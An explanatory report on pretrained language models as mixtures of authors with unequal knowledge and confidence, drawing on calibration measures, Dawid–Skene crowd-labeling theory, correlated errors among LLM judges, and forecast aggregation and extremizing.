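# Pretrained language models as mixtures of authors with unequal knowledge and confidence

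## Language models as predictors of many authors

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible continuation. Pretrained models learn those probabilities from the writing of many people, who differ in what they know, how sure they sound and whether they mean what they write. For example, if asked "At what temperature does water boil on the summit of Mount Everest?", a physicist would write about 70 °C, because the air pressure there is roughly a third of the pressure at sea level. A careless forum poster would write 100 °C, the figure taught in school. Someone joking would write an absurd answer that they don't believe.

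A program built to answer the question should output 70 °C, but one built to predict text should give each possible reply the probability that people would write it in that context, which may be a physics textbook or a thread of jokes. On the author-mixture account, pretrained models do something close to predicting text in this way, so the likely author of a passage affects both whether a model's answer is true and how confident it sounds.

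### Next-token prediction

Models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) defines a language model as a conditional distribution p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) over the next token given the tokens before it. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of a whole reply.

Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters θ to lower the cross-entropy loss,

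L(θ) = E[−log p_θ(u | c)],

where c is a context from the training corpus, u is the continuation that somebody wrote there, and E is the average over the corpus. The loss is small when the model gave high probability to the words that people wrote.

Suppose that after a certain context 60% of people write answer A and 40% write answer B, and the model gives A the probability q. Its average loss is −0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q). Using natural logarithms, this is 0.98 at q = 0.9, 0.69 at q = 0.5 and 0.67 at q = 0.6, which is the minimum. Raising q above 0.6 increases the average loss because the added loss when people write B outweighs the reduction when they write A. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, restate the textbook result that, in expectation, only the true conditional distribution minimizes this loss. The loss equals the unpredictability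 of the human text plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's distribution lies from the human one, and training can reduce only the divergence.

Real models only partly reach this ideal. The corpus may represent human writing badly, and training stops before the loss reaches its minimum. Errors also build up when a model continues its own output. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, 2025) measured models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters and found that larger ones accumulate this error at about the same rate as smaller ones. The account is therefore more reliable for short answers than for long essays.

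### The mixture equation

The corpus seldom records what kind of person wrote a passage or in what state of mind. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, write z for this unobserved author, including the author's beliefs, goals and emotions, and express the distribution of human continuations as

p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz.

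The probability of a continuation is a weighted sum over all possible authors. Each author contributes the probability that they would write the continuation, weighted by how well they fit the context.

Suppose, with invented numbers for the Everest question, that a forum context gives the physicist a weight of 0.3, the careless poster 0.5 and the joker 0.2. The physicist writes "70 °C" with probability 0.9, the poster with 0.1 and the joker with 0.05, so the mixture gives it 0.27 + 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.33. If the same three write "100 °C" with probabilities 0.02, 0.8 and 0.1, that answer gets about 0.43 and is the more likely of the two. If the question appears in a physics textbook instead, with weights of 0.9, 0.08 and 0.02, "70 °C" rises to 0.82 and "100 °C" falls to 0.08. Only the weights differ between the two contexts, since each author's probabilities stay the same.

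The equation is the law of total probability, so it holds for any body of text that has authors, and would hold even if a model matched the distribution without representing authors. Andreas makes the substantive claim that models form internal representations of the author and that these govern the text they predict next. Kang and colleagues build on that claim.

Andreas illustrates this with a toy encyclopedia in which each article has one writer. A third of the writers (type A) believe one set of propositions, a third (type B) believe a different set, and the rest believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each and trained a small recurrent network on them without labels for the writers. The network's samples contradicted one another, as the encyclopedia's articles did, but most individual samples were consistent with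 a single set of beliefs. 31% fitted a type A writer, 33% fitted a type B writer, and the remaining 36% required a writer who believed both sets. A simple linear classifier recovered the type of writer from the network's internal state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. Setting the initial state to the average for type A articles made the network produce type A propositions 89% of the time.

Where the writers disagree about a proposition, there is no reason to expect the model as a whole to hold a belief about it. In Andreas's view, beliefs in such a model belong to the particular authors it represents in context. The model does not start out committed to one author, and each token it samples narrows the range of authors it might be imitating, so an early slip into the forum poster's manner can carry through the rest of a reply. Andreas cautions that the toy world is far tidier than the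 web, and that the real models of 2022 inferred authors much less cleanly.

Authors also fall into groups, which Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) call "personas" in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*. A persona is a cluster of authors whose texts share features, such as a formal style and agreement with certain facts. They contrast the US Centers for Disease Control with the conspiracy site InfoWars on the subject of COVID vaccines. If reliable authors resemble one another, a model can apply what it learned about one to others. Joshi and colleagues note that without such groups, the older picture of language models implies that a model will repeat the most frequent statement, true or false.

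All of this describes a base model, which has been trained only to predict text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant using example dialogues, human preferences or rewards for good answers. Kang and colleagues argue that post-training makes the personality part of z largely independent of the context, so the assistant answers everyone in much the same voice.

### What authors differ in

"Reliable" conflates at least three properties of an author: knowledge (how often the author's beliefs are true), confidence (how sure the author sounds) and honesty (how well the author's writing matches those beliefs). An author can easily be high in one and low in another. The physicist may know the boiling point and still write "around 70 °C, I think". The forum poster is wrong, certain and honest. The joker may know as much physics as the physicist.

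*Truthful AI* (2021) makes the same distinction for machines. A system is truthful when its statements match the world and honest when they match its beliefs. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) use this distinction to test a model by pressuring it to make a false statement, asking it about the same fact in neutral terms, and comparing the two replies. A lie is a statement that differs from the speaker's belief and is meant to convince someone. The joker is therefore not lying, because the joke is not meant to convince anyone. But a predictor that imitates the joker still fails a user who wanted to know the boiling point, which is one reason to define honesty for models without reference to intent.

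*A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (2024) collects several definitions of honesty, from never asserting what one does not believe to being able to put everything in one's internal state into words. This report uses a narrower definition, that a model is honest when its own information supports both its statement and the confidence it expresses. An answer can meet this standard and still be false. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) use the term "honest mistake" for a falsehood that a model produces with real internal confidence, which only more knowledge can correct.

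Measuring what a model's information supports is the hard part. Ren and colleagues use the answer that a model gives consistently to neutral questions, while Yona and colleagues look at whether it would give the same answer if asked again. Both methods are sensible, but the mixture equation suggests a weakness, because a neutral question is also a context that makes some authors more likely than others. If plain phrasing leads the model to answer like the forum poster, both methods will record 100 °C as its belief, even if it would have answered 70 °C under a textbook heading. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) acknowledges more generally that honesty has no operational definition where researchers cannot tell what a model assesses as true.

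### Three forms of confidence

A model's confidence also takes several forms. One is token probability, the probability that the model assigns to the words of its answer. In open-ended replies, the same answer can be worded in many ways, such as "70 °C" and "It boils at about 70 °C", so the probabilities of these wordings should be combined. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, therefore sample 50 replies, group them by meaning and use the largest group's share as the measure of confidence. A second form is the number that a model gives when a user asks how sure it is, and a third is tone, the difference between "it is 70 °C" and "it might be 70 °C". Refusing to answer is a further signal. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) treats refusals, numbers and hedging words as separate signals and compares them.

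The training objective does not force a model's stated confidence to agree with its token probabilities. A stated confidence score is predicted text, and on the author-mixture account it is the number a likely author would write. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, compared stated scores with token probabilities in 30 models on eight classification tasks. The average question-level correlation between the two was only 0.135, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

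Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, measured the confidence of 23 models separately by token probability, stated numbers and tone. On multiple-choice questions, token probabilities matched accuracy best, followed by tone and then stated numbers. The stated numbers clustered on multiples of five, and some fell below 25% on questions with four options, where random guessing is right 25% of the time. In a smaller check without answer options, tone did better than the average token probability. But tone is the hardest of the three to score. When Terranova and colleagues asked people what range of probability a hedged answer conveyed, the ranges for English answers averaged about 23 percentage points wide.

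### Measuring calibration

Confidence is calibrated when it agrees with accuracy: of the answers given 70% confidence, 70% are right. The usual summary is expected calibration error (ECE). Guo and colleagues sort n answers into M bins by confidence and compute

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|,

where |Bₘ| is the number of answers in bin m, acc the share of them that are right, and conf their average confidence. Suppose a model gives ten answers:

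| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.3. Overall the model looks faultless, with an average confidence of 0.7 and seven right answers out of ten. The bins expose overconfidence in one half and underconfidence in the other. (Ten answers are far too few for a real estimate.)

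A model can have a low ECE and still give no help to someone deciding which answers to trust. If the model had given all ten answers a confidence of 0.7, its ECE would be zero, but its confidence scores would not distinguish the seven right answers from the three wrong ones. Yona and colleagues make the same point with a constant confidence of 0.6, and call the missing quality "discrimination".

### Calibrated about text, wrong about the world

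The cross-entropy loss pushes base models toward calibration, even though nobody trains them for it. To explain why, Nakkiran and colleagues consider a model that is 70% confident on some set of questions but right on only 60% of them. Shifting some probability away from its most likely answers on those questions would lower the loss, and training should already have made such an easy improvement. This argument applies only to questions like those in the training data, and only if the model can, in effect, predict the spread of its own answers before it produces the first word. In more than 650 evaluations, nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated. Many post-trained models were not, and neither were base models that reasoned step by step through math problems.

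In this argument, however, the "right" answer is the one in the training text. On trivia questions the text mostly agrees with the facts, so a model calibrated to the text is also calibrated to the facts. This fails for the Everest question in the invented forum above, where 43% of the replies say 100 °C and a perfect predictor therefore gives that answer a probability of 0.43. Across a hundred such misconceptions, the predictor's ECE would be zero measured against human replies but 0.43 measured against physics, because its top answer would be wrong every time at 43% confidence.

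Even a corpus with no errors would not make a calibrated model reliable. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) consider facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthday facts in a corpus appear exactly once, they expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. When the context calls for a date and the model has no information about the person's birthday, it can stay calibrated by spreading its probability evenly over the calendar, but almost any date it produces will be false. It might also write "I don't know", but only as often as authors do in that position.

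False beliefs that many people share are a different problem, because the model has learned them well. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models on 5,000 math problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the errors were random, the largest model (86 million parameters) gave the correct solution 59% of the probability, somewhat more than its half of the text. When the errors all followed one false rule, the correct solution got between 43.5% and 48.8% at every model size, and closer to half after adjusting for answer length. A false rule of another design did lose some probability to the truth, so consistency does not always protect an error. But the two solutions were equally common and had the same format, so the models had no sign of which source was more reliable.

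## How crowd-labeling theory weighs unequal annotators

Statisticians studied sources that differ in reliability long before language models existed. In crowd labeling, several people label the same items, such as X-rays or sentences, without an answer key. Some annotators are more reliable than others, but nobody knows in advance which ones. Statisticians try to infer both the true labels and each annotator's reliability from the annotators' labels alone.

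The simplest method is a majority vote, which assumes that all annotators are equally expert, as Paun, Carpenter and colleagues (2018) point out in *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation*. Annotators can agree by making the same mistake, although many projects treat high agreement as a sign of quality. Two annotators who always answered yes-or-no items incorrectly would agree perfectly. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014) note in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* that even two annotators who are each right on 80% of such items will both be wrong on 4% of them by chance.

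### The Dawid–Skene model

Dawid and Skene (1979) introduced the standard alternative in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* to estimate individual doctors' error rates when the patient's true condition was unavailable. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, describe the original data: five anaesthetists rated the health of 45 patients before surgery on a four-point scale, and one of them rated every patient three times.

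In the model, each item i has an unobserved true label tᵢ. The prevalence πₖ is the share of items whose true label is k. Each annotator j has a confusion matrix, a table whose entry rⱼ(l | k) is the probability that the annotator gives the label l when the truth is k. The diagonal entries, where l = k, are the annotator's reliabilities for each class. Given an item's true label, the annotators choose their labels independently.

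For someone who knew the prevalences and the confusion matrices, Bayes' rule would give the probability of each true label:

P(tᵢ = k | labels) ∝ πₖ · ∏ⱼ rⱼ(yᵢⱼ | k),

where yᵢⱼ is the label that annotator j gave to item i.

Passonneau and Carpenter work through a case with two categories, which make up 20% and 80% of the items. Two annotators choose category 1 and a third chooses category 2:

| Annotator's label | Probability if the truth is 1 | Probability if the truth is 2 |
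|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 says "1" | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Annotator 2 says "1" | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Annotator 3 says "2" | 0.10 | 0.80 |

Multiplying each column by the prevalence gives 0.00975 for category 1 and 0.0768 for category 2, so category 1, the majority's choice, has a probability of only 0.11. This is partly because category 1 is rare, but its probability would be only 0.34 even if the categories were equally common, because the first two annotators often say "1" when the truth is 2, whereas the third seldom says "2" when the truth is 1.

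The confusion matrix has a separate row for each true label because an annotator may err more often on one label than on another. Suppose a radiologist reports a tumor in 95% of the patients who have one and in 50% of those who don't. A positive report multiplies the odds of a tumor by only 1.9 (0.95/0.50), but a negative report divides them by 10 (0.50/0.05). An annotator who says "yes" 90% of the time regardless of the truth gives no information, and that annotator's labels cancel out of the formula. If 90% of the items were truly "yes", this annotator would still be right 82% of the time, so accuracy alone can be a poor guide to how informative a source's answers are.

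### Log-odds weights

The formula becomes a weighted vote when there are two equally common labels, +1 and −1, and annotator j has the same reliability pⱼ on both. If the annotator votes xⱼ = +1, the probability of that vote is pⱼ when the truth is +1 and 1 − pⱼ when it is −1. The vote therefore multiplies the odds of +1 by pⱼ/(1 − pⱼ), and a vote of −1 divides them by the same amount. Independence allows the factors to be multiplied, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

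ln [P(t = +1 | votes) / P(t = −1 | votes)] = Σⱼ wⱼxⱼ, where wⱼ = ln(pⱼ/(1 − pⱼ)).

The best guess is the sign of this sum. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, attribute the rule to Nitzan and Paroush (1982). An annotator with a reliability of 0.5 gets a weight of zero, and one below 0.5 gets a negative weight because its votes are usually right once reversed.

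Take three annotators, A, B and C, with reliabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6. A majority vote is right when all three are right (0.324), when A and exactly one of the others are right (0.432), or when B and C are right and A is wrong (0.036). That adds up to 79.2%, against 90% for A alone. The log-odds weights are 2.20 for A and 0.41 each for B and C, so B and C can never outvote A. Their votes still affect how sure to be:

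| Votes | Share of items | Probability that A is right |
|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 34% | 0.95 |
| Either B or C opposes A | 48% | 0.90 |
| B and C both oppose A | 18% | 0.80 |

In the last row, A's vote multiplies the odds by 9 and each opposing vote divides them by 1.5, leaving odds of 4 to 1 for A's answer. Six annotators like B would all have to vote against A to overturn it. This evidence-weighted answer differs from that of a linear pool, which averages the sources' probabilities.

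These weights require known reliabilities, and estimated reliabilities can be misleading. An annotator who got three test questions right out of three has an estimated reliability of 1 and therefore an infinite weight. For cases with few test questions, Berend and Kontorovich analyze the more cautious weight p̂ − ½, where p̂ is the estimated reliability. This weight never exceeds 0.5, but they note that it cannot take full advantage of a single outstanding expert. They also show that no rule based on estimated reliabilities is best for every set of true reliabilities.

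### Learning reliabilities without an answer key

True labels would reveal the reliabilities, and reliabilities would reveal the probable labels. Dawid and Skene start with a rough guess at one and alternate between the two, using a procedure called expectation-maximization (EM). Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, describe the steps, which in the notation used here are:

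1. Make an initial guess at the true labels, for example by majority vote, and use it to estimate the prevalences and confusion matrices.
2. Use Bayes' rule to compute qᵢₖ, the probability that item i truly has label k.
3. Re-estimate each confusion matrix by counting labels, with each item counted in proportion to qᵢₖ: rⱼ(l | k) = Σᵢ qᵢₖ·1[yᵢⱼ = l] / Σᵢ qᵢₖ. The new prevalence πₖ is the average of qᵢₖ.
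4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

Dawid and Skene call the procedure "slow but sure". Each round raises the likelihood (the probability that the model gives to the observed labels) or leaves it unchanged.

The three annotators above show why the procedure is slow. Suppose there are unlimited items and each annotator has a single reliability. A agrees with the majority vote on 82% of items and B and C on 76% each, so the procedure starts from 0.82, 0.76 and 0.76. These figures overstate the reliability of B and C, who often form the majority together. When B and C oppose A, step 2 at first gives A's label a probability of 0.31. Step 3 then lowers the estimated reliability of B and C to 0.70, which raises the probability of A's label in the next round. In the sixth round A's label becomes the more probable, and over many more rounds the estimates approach 0.9, 0.6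 and 0.6.

Keeping probabilities in step 2, rather than committing to one label, affects the result. *Towards Good Practices for Efficiently Annotating Large-Scale Image Classification Datasets* (Liao, Kar and Fidler, 2021) describes both steps as choosing the single most probable value. Without prior information about the annotators, that version would never move beyond the majority vote in this example. The starting weights are 1.52 for A and 1.15 each for B and C, so B and C together outweigh A whenever they both disagree with A, and the estimates never change.

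Walter and Irwig apply the same model to chest X-rays of 1,692 men from asbestos mines and mills, which three experienced readers examined for thickening of the lung lining. Judged against the majority opinion, the readers missed 14.5%, 25% and 15.8% of the true cases. The fitted model put these rates at 23.5%, 35.6% and 25.1%, though with standard errors of 11 to 17 percentage points. Small samples can also make estimates unrealistically certain. Pullin and colleagues note that EM often returns probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, and they add a mild prior assumption that annotators do better than a coin flip.

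### Difficulty, guessing, skipping and confidence

The basic model treats all items with the same true label as equally hard. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, drop this assumption by borrowing from the theory of educational tests. In their model, the probability that annotator j labels item i correctly is

λᵢ + (1 − λᵢ) · σ(δᵢ(αⱼ − βᵢ)),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), αⱼ is the annotator's ability, βᵢ is the item's difficulty, δᵢ sets how sharply the item separates strong annotators from weak ones, and λᵢ is the chance of guessing correctly. Ability can differ between true positives and true negatives.

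If λ = 0 and δ = 1, and A and B are 90% and 60% reliable on an item of zero difficulty, then on an item with a difficulty of 2.2, A is right 50% of the time and B only 14%. Random answers to a yes-or-no question would be right half the time, so an item this hard must mislead people like B. The boiling point of water on Everest is such an item for people who remember the 100 °C they learned in school. A model with no difficulty parameter would count each of their answers as further evidence for 100 °C.

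A model can also treat guessing as a trait of the annotator. Paun and colleagues compare six models, including MACE, in which an annotator either knows the true label and gives it or falls back on a personal habit, such as always choosing the first option. Across four datasets, models with separate parameters for each annotator generally did better, although they could overfit when annotators had labeled only a few items.

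Annotators may also skip items. *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing* (Bonald and Combes, 2016) proves that log-odds weights remain optimal if skips are random, with a skipped item adding nothing to the sum. But skips carry information if people skip what they don't know. *Does Confidence Reporting from the Crowd Benefit Crowdsourcing Performance?* (Li and Varshney, 2017) studies workers who answer several small questions and honestly skip those they are unsure about. Its rule gives a worker who answers n questions a weight of μ⁻ⁿ, where μ is the crowd's average accuracy on the questions it answers. At μ = 0.8, a worker who answers three questions gets a weight of 1.95, and a worker who answers one gets 1.25.

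Li and Varshney then let workers report confidence as well. A worker who stated the exact probability of being right would supply the p that the log-odds formula needs. But people can distinguish only about seven levels of confidence, and under Li and Varshney's rule coarse reports leave the weights unchanged. Estimating μ from the reports also worked less well overall than estimating it from test questions or comparison with the majority. This finding is narrow because their rule maximizes the average weight on the correct answer and doesn't consider how often an individual is right at each level of confidence.

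An aggregator with that information could use even a two-level report. Suppose an annotator says "sure" half the time and is right on 90% of those items and 60% of the rest. A sure vote should then get a weight of 2.20 and an unsure one 0.41. Without the reports, every vote would get a weight of 1.10, based on the overall accuracy of 75%. If the annotator is right 75% of the time in both cases, the reports add nothing. Overconfidence does no harm if the aggregator can measure it, because an annotator who claims 99% and is right 90% of the time gets the weight for 90%. The reports need to separate right answers from wrong ones, which is called discrimination in section 1. If the aggregator has to treat the stated confidence as the probability of being right, the reports also need to be calibrated.

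### What identification requires

A model is identified if only one set of parameters could have produced the observed label frequencies. *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021) reports that Dawid and Skene offered an estimation procedure without proving that their model is identified, and that identification remains unclear for models with item difficulty. Walter and Irwig compare the number of unknowns with the number of independent frequencies in the data. With yes-or-no labels, R annotators have R false-positive rates and R false-negative rates, and the prevalence brings the total to 2R + 1 unknowns. Their labels can form 2ᴿ patterns, whose frequencies provide 2ᴿ − 1 independent numbers. Two annotators give five unknowns but only three independent numbers, while three annotators give seven of each, so three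 is the minimum without further assumptions.

Bonald and Combes show how agreement alone can reveal reliability when the labels are equally common and each annotator has one reliability. Let sⱼ = 2pⱼ − 1, which is 0 for a coin flip and 1 for perfect accuracy. For two annotators, let c be twice their rate of agreement minus 1. If their errors are independent given the truth, c is the product of their two values of s. For any three annotators, therefore,

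s_A² = c_AB · c_AC / c_BC.

In the running example, A agrees with B on 58% of items and with C on 58%, while B and C agree on 52%. The values of c are 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04. Without checking any answers, we can then calculate that s_A² = 0.64, s_A = 0.8 and A's reliability is 0.9.

The calculation compares how often annotators agree, so the same identifiable annotators must label many of the same items. At least three of them must do better or worse than chance. Even then, reliabilities of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4 would produce the same agreement rates as 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, with every true label reversed. Bonald and Combes rule out the reversed solution by assuming that annotators are, on average, better than chance. Han and colleagues rule it out by excluding annotators who do worse than chance.

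It also takes a lot of data. B and C agree only two percentage points more often than coin flips would, but with 100 items the standard error of an agreement rate is about five points. In Bonald and Combes's analysis, halving the s of both B and C would multiply the number of items needed to measure A's reliability by roughly 16.

### How correlated errors break the estimates

*Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls conditional independence the key assumption of the Dawid–Skene model. Under this assumption, annotators can agree often, but only because each is responding to the true label. If they also agree because they copied one another or learned the same mistake, the model treats that agreement as evidence of accuracy.

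If C copies every answer from B, both are still right 60% of the time and each still agrees with A on 58% of items, but c_BC rises from 0.04 to 1. The formula then gives B and C a reliability of 1.0 and A a reliability of 0.58. Even if C copies only one answer in eight, agreement between B and C rises from 52% to 58%, the same as for the other pairs, and the formula gives all three annotators a reliability of 0.7, although A is the most reliable.

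Walter and Irwig warn of this error, in which a skilled observer seems worse because the others make the same mistakes. They note that it could explain why the second reader appeared the least accurate in the X-ray results. With only three annotators, there is no data left over to test this. A fourth would provide 15 numbers for 9 unknowns, enough to check whether the annotators' errors fit the assumption of independence, although the test may miss real dependence.

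Knowing each annotator's error rates isn't always enough to combine their labels correctly when their errors are correlated. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) constructs a case with three language models as annotators, two of which share much of their training data. In this case, a rule that uses each model's correct error rates but assumes their errors are independent chooses the opposite label from the one the correct Bayesian calculation gives.

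Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the dependence among nine language models from seven families, released in 2024 and 2025. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, and an error meant disagreeing with the majority of 100 human annotators. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the number of independent votes they are worth is roughly

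n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, the effective number of independent judges is 2.18. All nine models were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Their majority vote was right 72% of the time, compared with about 94% for independent judges with the same error rates and 71.8% for the best single model. Shared item difficulty explained only a small part of the shortfall from independent judges. Dawid–Skene and accuracy-weighted voting recovered at most 11% of that shortfall, even with access to the correct labels. The human majority is an imperfect standard for sentences on which people disagree, so some of these "errors" may be defensible readings. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) identifies shared pretraining data, model families and post-training as likely sources of dependence among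 such judges.

Shared disagreement with the majority can also reflect a real difference of opinion rather than error. In *NUTMEG* (2025), Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens simulated 150 annotators, 80% from one group and 20% from another, with the two groups holding different true opinions on some items. Standard models, including Dawid–Skene, recovered the larger group's opinions but did worse on the smaller group's as the share of disputed items rose. A model that inferred a separate answer for each group recovered most of both groups' opinions, but it needed to know which group each annotator belonged to.

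### From annotators to authors

A training corpus resembles a huge crowd-labeling project in which authors of unequal reliability have answered overlapping questions. A system that could infer their reliabilities might prefer one physicist to many careless posters. The comparison holds only in part:

| Crowd labeling | Text by many authors | Where the analogy fails |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators with known identities | Authors | Most text has no reliable link to the same author's other writing |
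| Items that several annotators label | Questions that several texts answer | Authors choose their topics, so their silence is not random |
| Confusion matrix | How often an author writes true or false statements | Authors may joke or lie, and their reliability changes with the topic |
| Errors independent given the truth | Separate mistakes by separate authors | Authors copy one another and share misconceptions |
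| Reported confidence | Epistemic markers, such as "I'm sure" or "I think" | Markers also reflect genre and personality |
| Hidden true label | The fact of the matter | Predicting text never requires a variable for truth |

The lack of identities is perhaps the easiest problem to fix. Paun and colleagues include a version of Dawid–Skene that draws each annotator's reliability from a population-wide distribution, so the estimate for someone with few labels stays close to the average. Han and colleagues suggest predicting an annotator's ability from traits such as education. Language models could similarly use personas to judge the reliability of text, though whether training teaches them to do so is an empirical question.

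Authors' choice of topic is harder to correct for. Crowd-labeling theory needs annotators who are better than chance on average. Authors in general may meet this condition even if those who choose to write about a particular conspiracy theory do not. Within such a topic, agreement alone cannot distinguish a reliable majority from a mistaken one. Copying worsens the problem, since web pages often repeat other pages, and one copied answer in eight was enough to hide the best annotator in the example above.

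A deeper difference is that a language model has no built-in variable for truth, though this is easy to overstate. Like pretraining, Dawid and Skene's procedure only maximizes the probability of the observed data, in this case labels, and its objective has no term for truth. The statistician adds a hidden variable with one value for each possible label. This variable tends to match the truth because, if errors are independent, the truth is the only thing that makes annotators agree. Representing what is true might likewise help a language model predict text, since the facts help explain why unrelated authors write the same thing. But a shared textbook or a popular myth also explains agreement, and can predict the next word just as well.

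A crowd-labeling system reports the most probable true label, but a language model predicts what people write. Even if it had inferred the truth, it would still give a common mistake the probability that people write it, as in the forum example of section 1.

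## Averaging authors, and when a model can beat them

Suppose ten authors answer a question with two possible answers, A and B, equally likely at the outset. Each author is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. Seven write A and three write B. A linear pool averages the ten answers and gives A a probability of 0.70. Under Bayes' rule, each vote for A multiplies the odds of A by 7/3 (0.7/0.3), and each vote for B cancels one for A. The four remaining votes give odds of (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, so the evidence-weighted probability of A is about 0.97.

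Training pushes a text predictor toward the pool's number. Suppose a reader has seen all ten texts and must predict what an eleventh author of the same kind will write. There is a 97% chance that A is true, in which case the author writes A 70% of the time, and a 3% chance that B is true, in which case the author writes A 30% of the time. The author therefore writes A with probability of about 0.69, and training rewards that prediction even though the reader is 97% sure that A is true.

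The gap grows with more text. If 70 of 100 authors write A, the 30 opposing votes cancel 30 of the votes for A, and the remaining 40 put the odds of A above 100 trillion to one, while the pool still gives A a probability of 0.70.

The pool's probability for A would be even lower if it averaged the authors' degrees of belief instead of their answers. Seven well-calibrated authors would give A a probability of 0.7 and three would give it 0.3, for an average of 0.58.

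### Why averaging makes good forecasts underconfident

Forecasters who combine expert opinions have long known about this problem. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2019) credits two papers with showing that the linear pool, a weighted average of forecasts, is underconfident: Hora's *Probability Judgments for Continuous Quantities* (2004) and Ranjan and Gneiting's *Combining probability forecasts* (2010). Ranjan and Gneiting show that a weighted average of two or more different forecasts is always uncalibrated, even if each forecast is calibrated.

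An example from Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, makes this concrete. A basket holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws one at random, and two forecasters each see a separate flip of it before estimating the probability that it has two heads. The correct estimate is 2/3 after heads and 0 after tails. Each forecaster is calibrated, because two thirds of the coins that land heads are two-headed. Their average is not:

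| Two flips | Share of trials | Average forecast | Coins that are two-headed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both heads | 62.5% | 0.67 | 80% |
| One heads, one tails | 25% | 0.33 | 0% |
| Both tails | 12.5% | 0 | 0% |

In the first two rows the average is too close to one half, where both forecasters started.

A short calculation shows that this happens whenever calibrated forecasts differ. Let Y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, let p₁ and p₂ be two calibrated forecasts, and let p̄ be their average. Any calibrated forecast p satisfies Cov(p, Y) = Var(p). It follows that

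Cov(p̄, Y) = ½[Var(p₁) + Var(p₂)] = Var(p̄) + ¼Var(p₁ − p₂).

If p̄ were calibrated, the last term would be zero, so the two forecasters would always agree. If they sometimes disagree, a straight line fitted to the outcomes against p̄ has a slope greater than 1. In the coin example, the covariance is 1/12 and the variance of p̄ is 1/18, so the slope is 1.5.

Lichtendahl and colleagues attribute the effect to double counting. Each forecast combines the forecaster's own evidence with a starting estimate that everyone shares. Averaging counts that shared estimate once for each forecaster, when it should count only once in total.

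The usual remedy is to push the average toward 0 or 1, which forecasters call extremizing. One common formula replaces p with

pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ), where a > 1.

This raises the odds to the power a. For the ten authors above, a = 4 turns 0.70 into the correct 0.97. For the hundred authors with the same 70% share, the correct exponent is 40. The correct exponent therefore depends on the number of independent sources, so it can't be chosen from the average alone.

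The formula can also move a forecast in the wrong direction. Lichtendahl and colleagues use the example of Phoenix, where it rains on about 10% of days. Suppose two forecasters with independent evidence each predict a 40% chance of rain. Each one's evidence multiplies the odds of rain by six, so together they justify a forecast of 80%. The formula with a = 2 would instead lower the forecast to 31%, because it moves forecasts away from 50% rather than away from the 10% base rate.

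### When the evidence overlaps

Suppose that both forecasters in the coin example saw the same flip. After heads, each still reports 2/3, and the correct combined estimate is also 2/3 because the second report adds no information. Extremizing it to 4/5, which was right for two separate flips, would make it overconfident. Satopää and colleagues point out that the forecasts are identical in the two cases, so anyone combining them needs to know or assume something about the information behind them.

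In some cases the combined forecast should be less extreme than the average. Lichtendahl and colleagues consider two experts who predict whether a borrower will default. Both start by treating every default rate as equally likely, so an expert who has seen d defaults among n borrowers gives the next borrower a (d + 1)/(n + 2) probability of default. Suppose each expert has seen two borrowers and they report 3/4 and 1/2, which average to 0.625. If they saw four different borrowers, three of the four defaulted and the correct answer is 4/6, or 0.67. If they had one borrower in common, that borrower must have defaulted, because the first expert saw two defaults. Together they then saw two defaults among three borrowers, so the correct answer is 3/5, or 0.60, which is lower than the average because the average counts the shared default twice.

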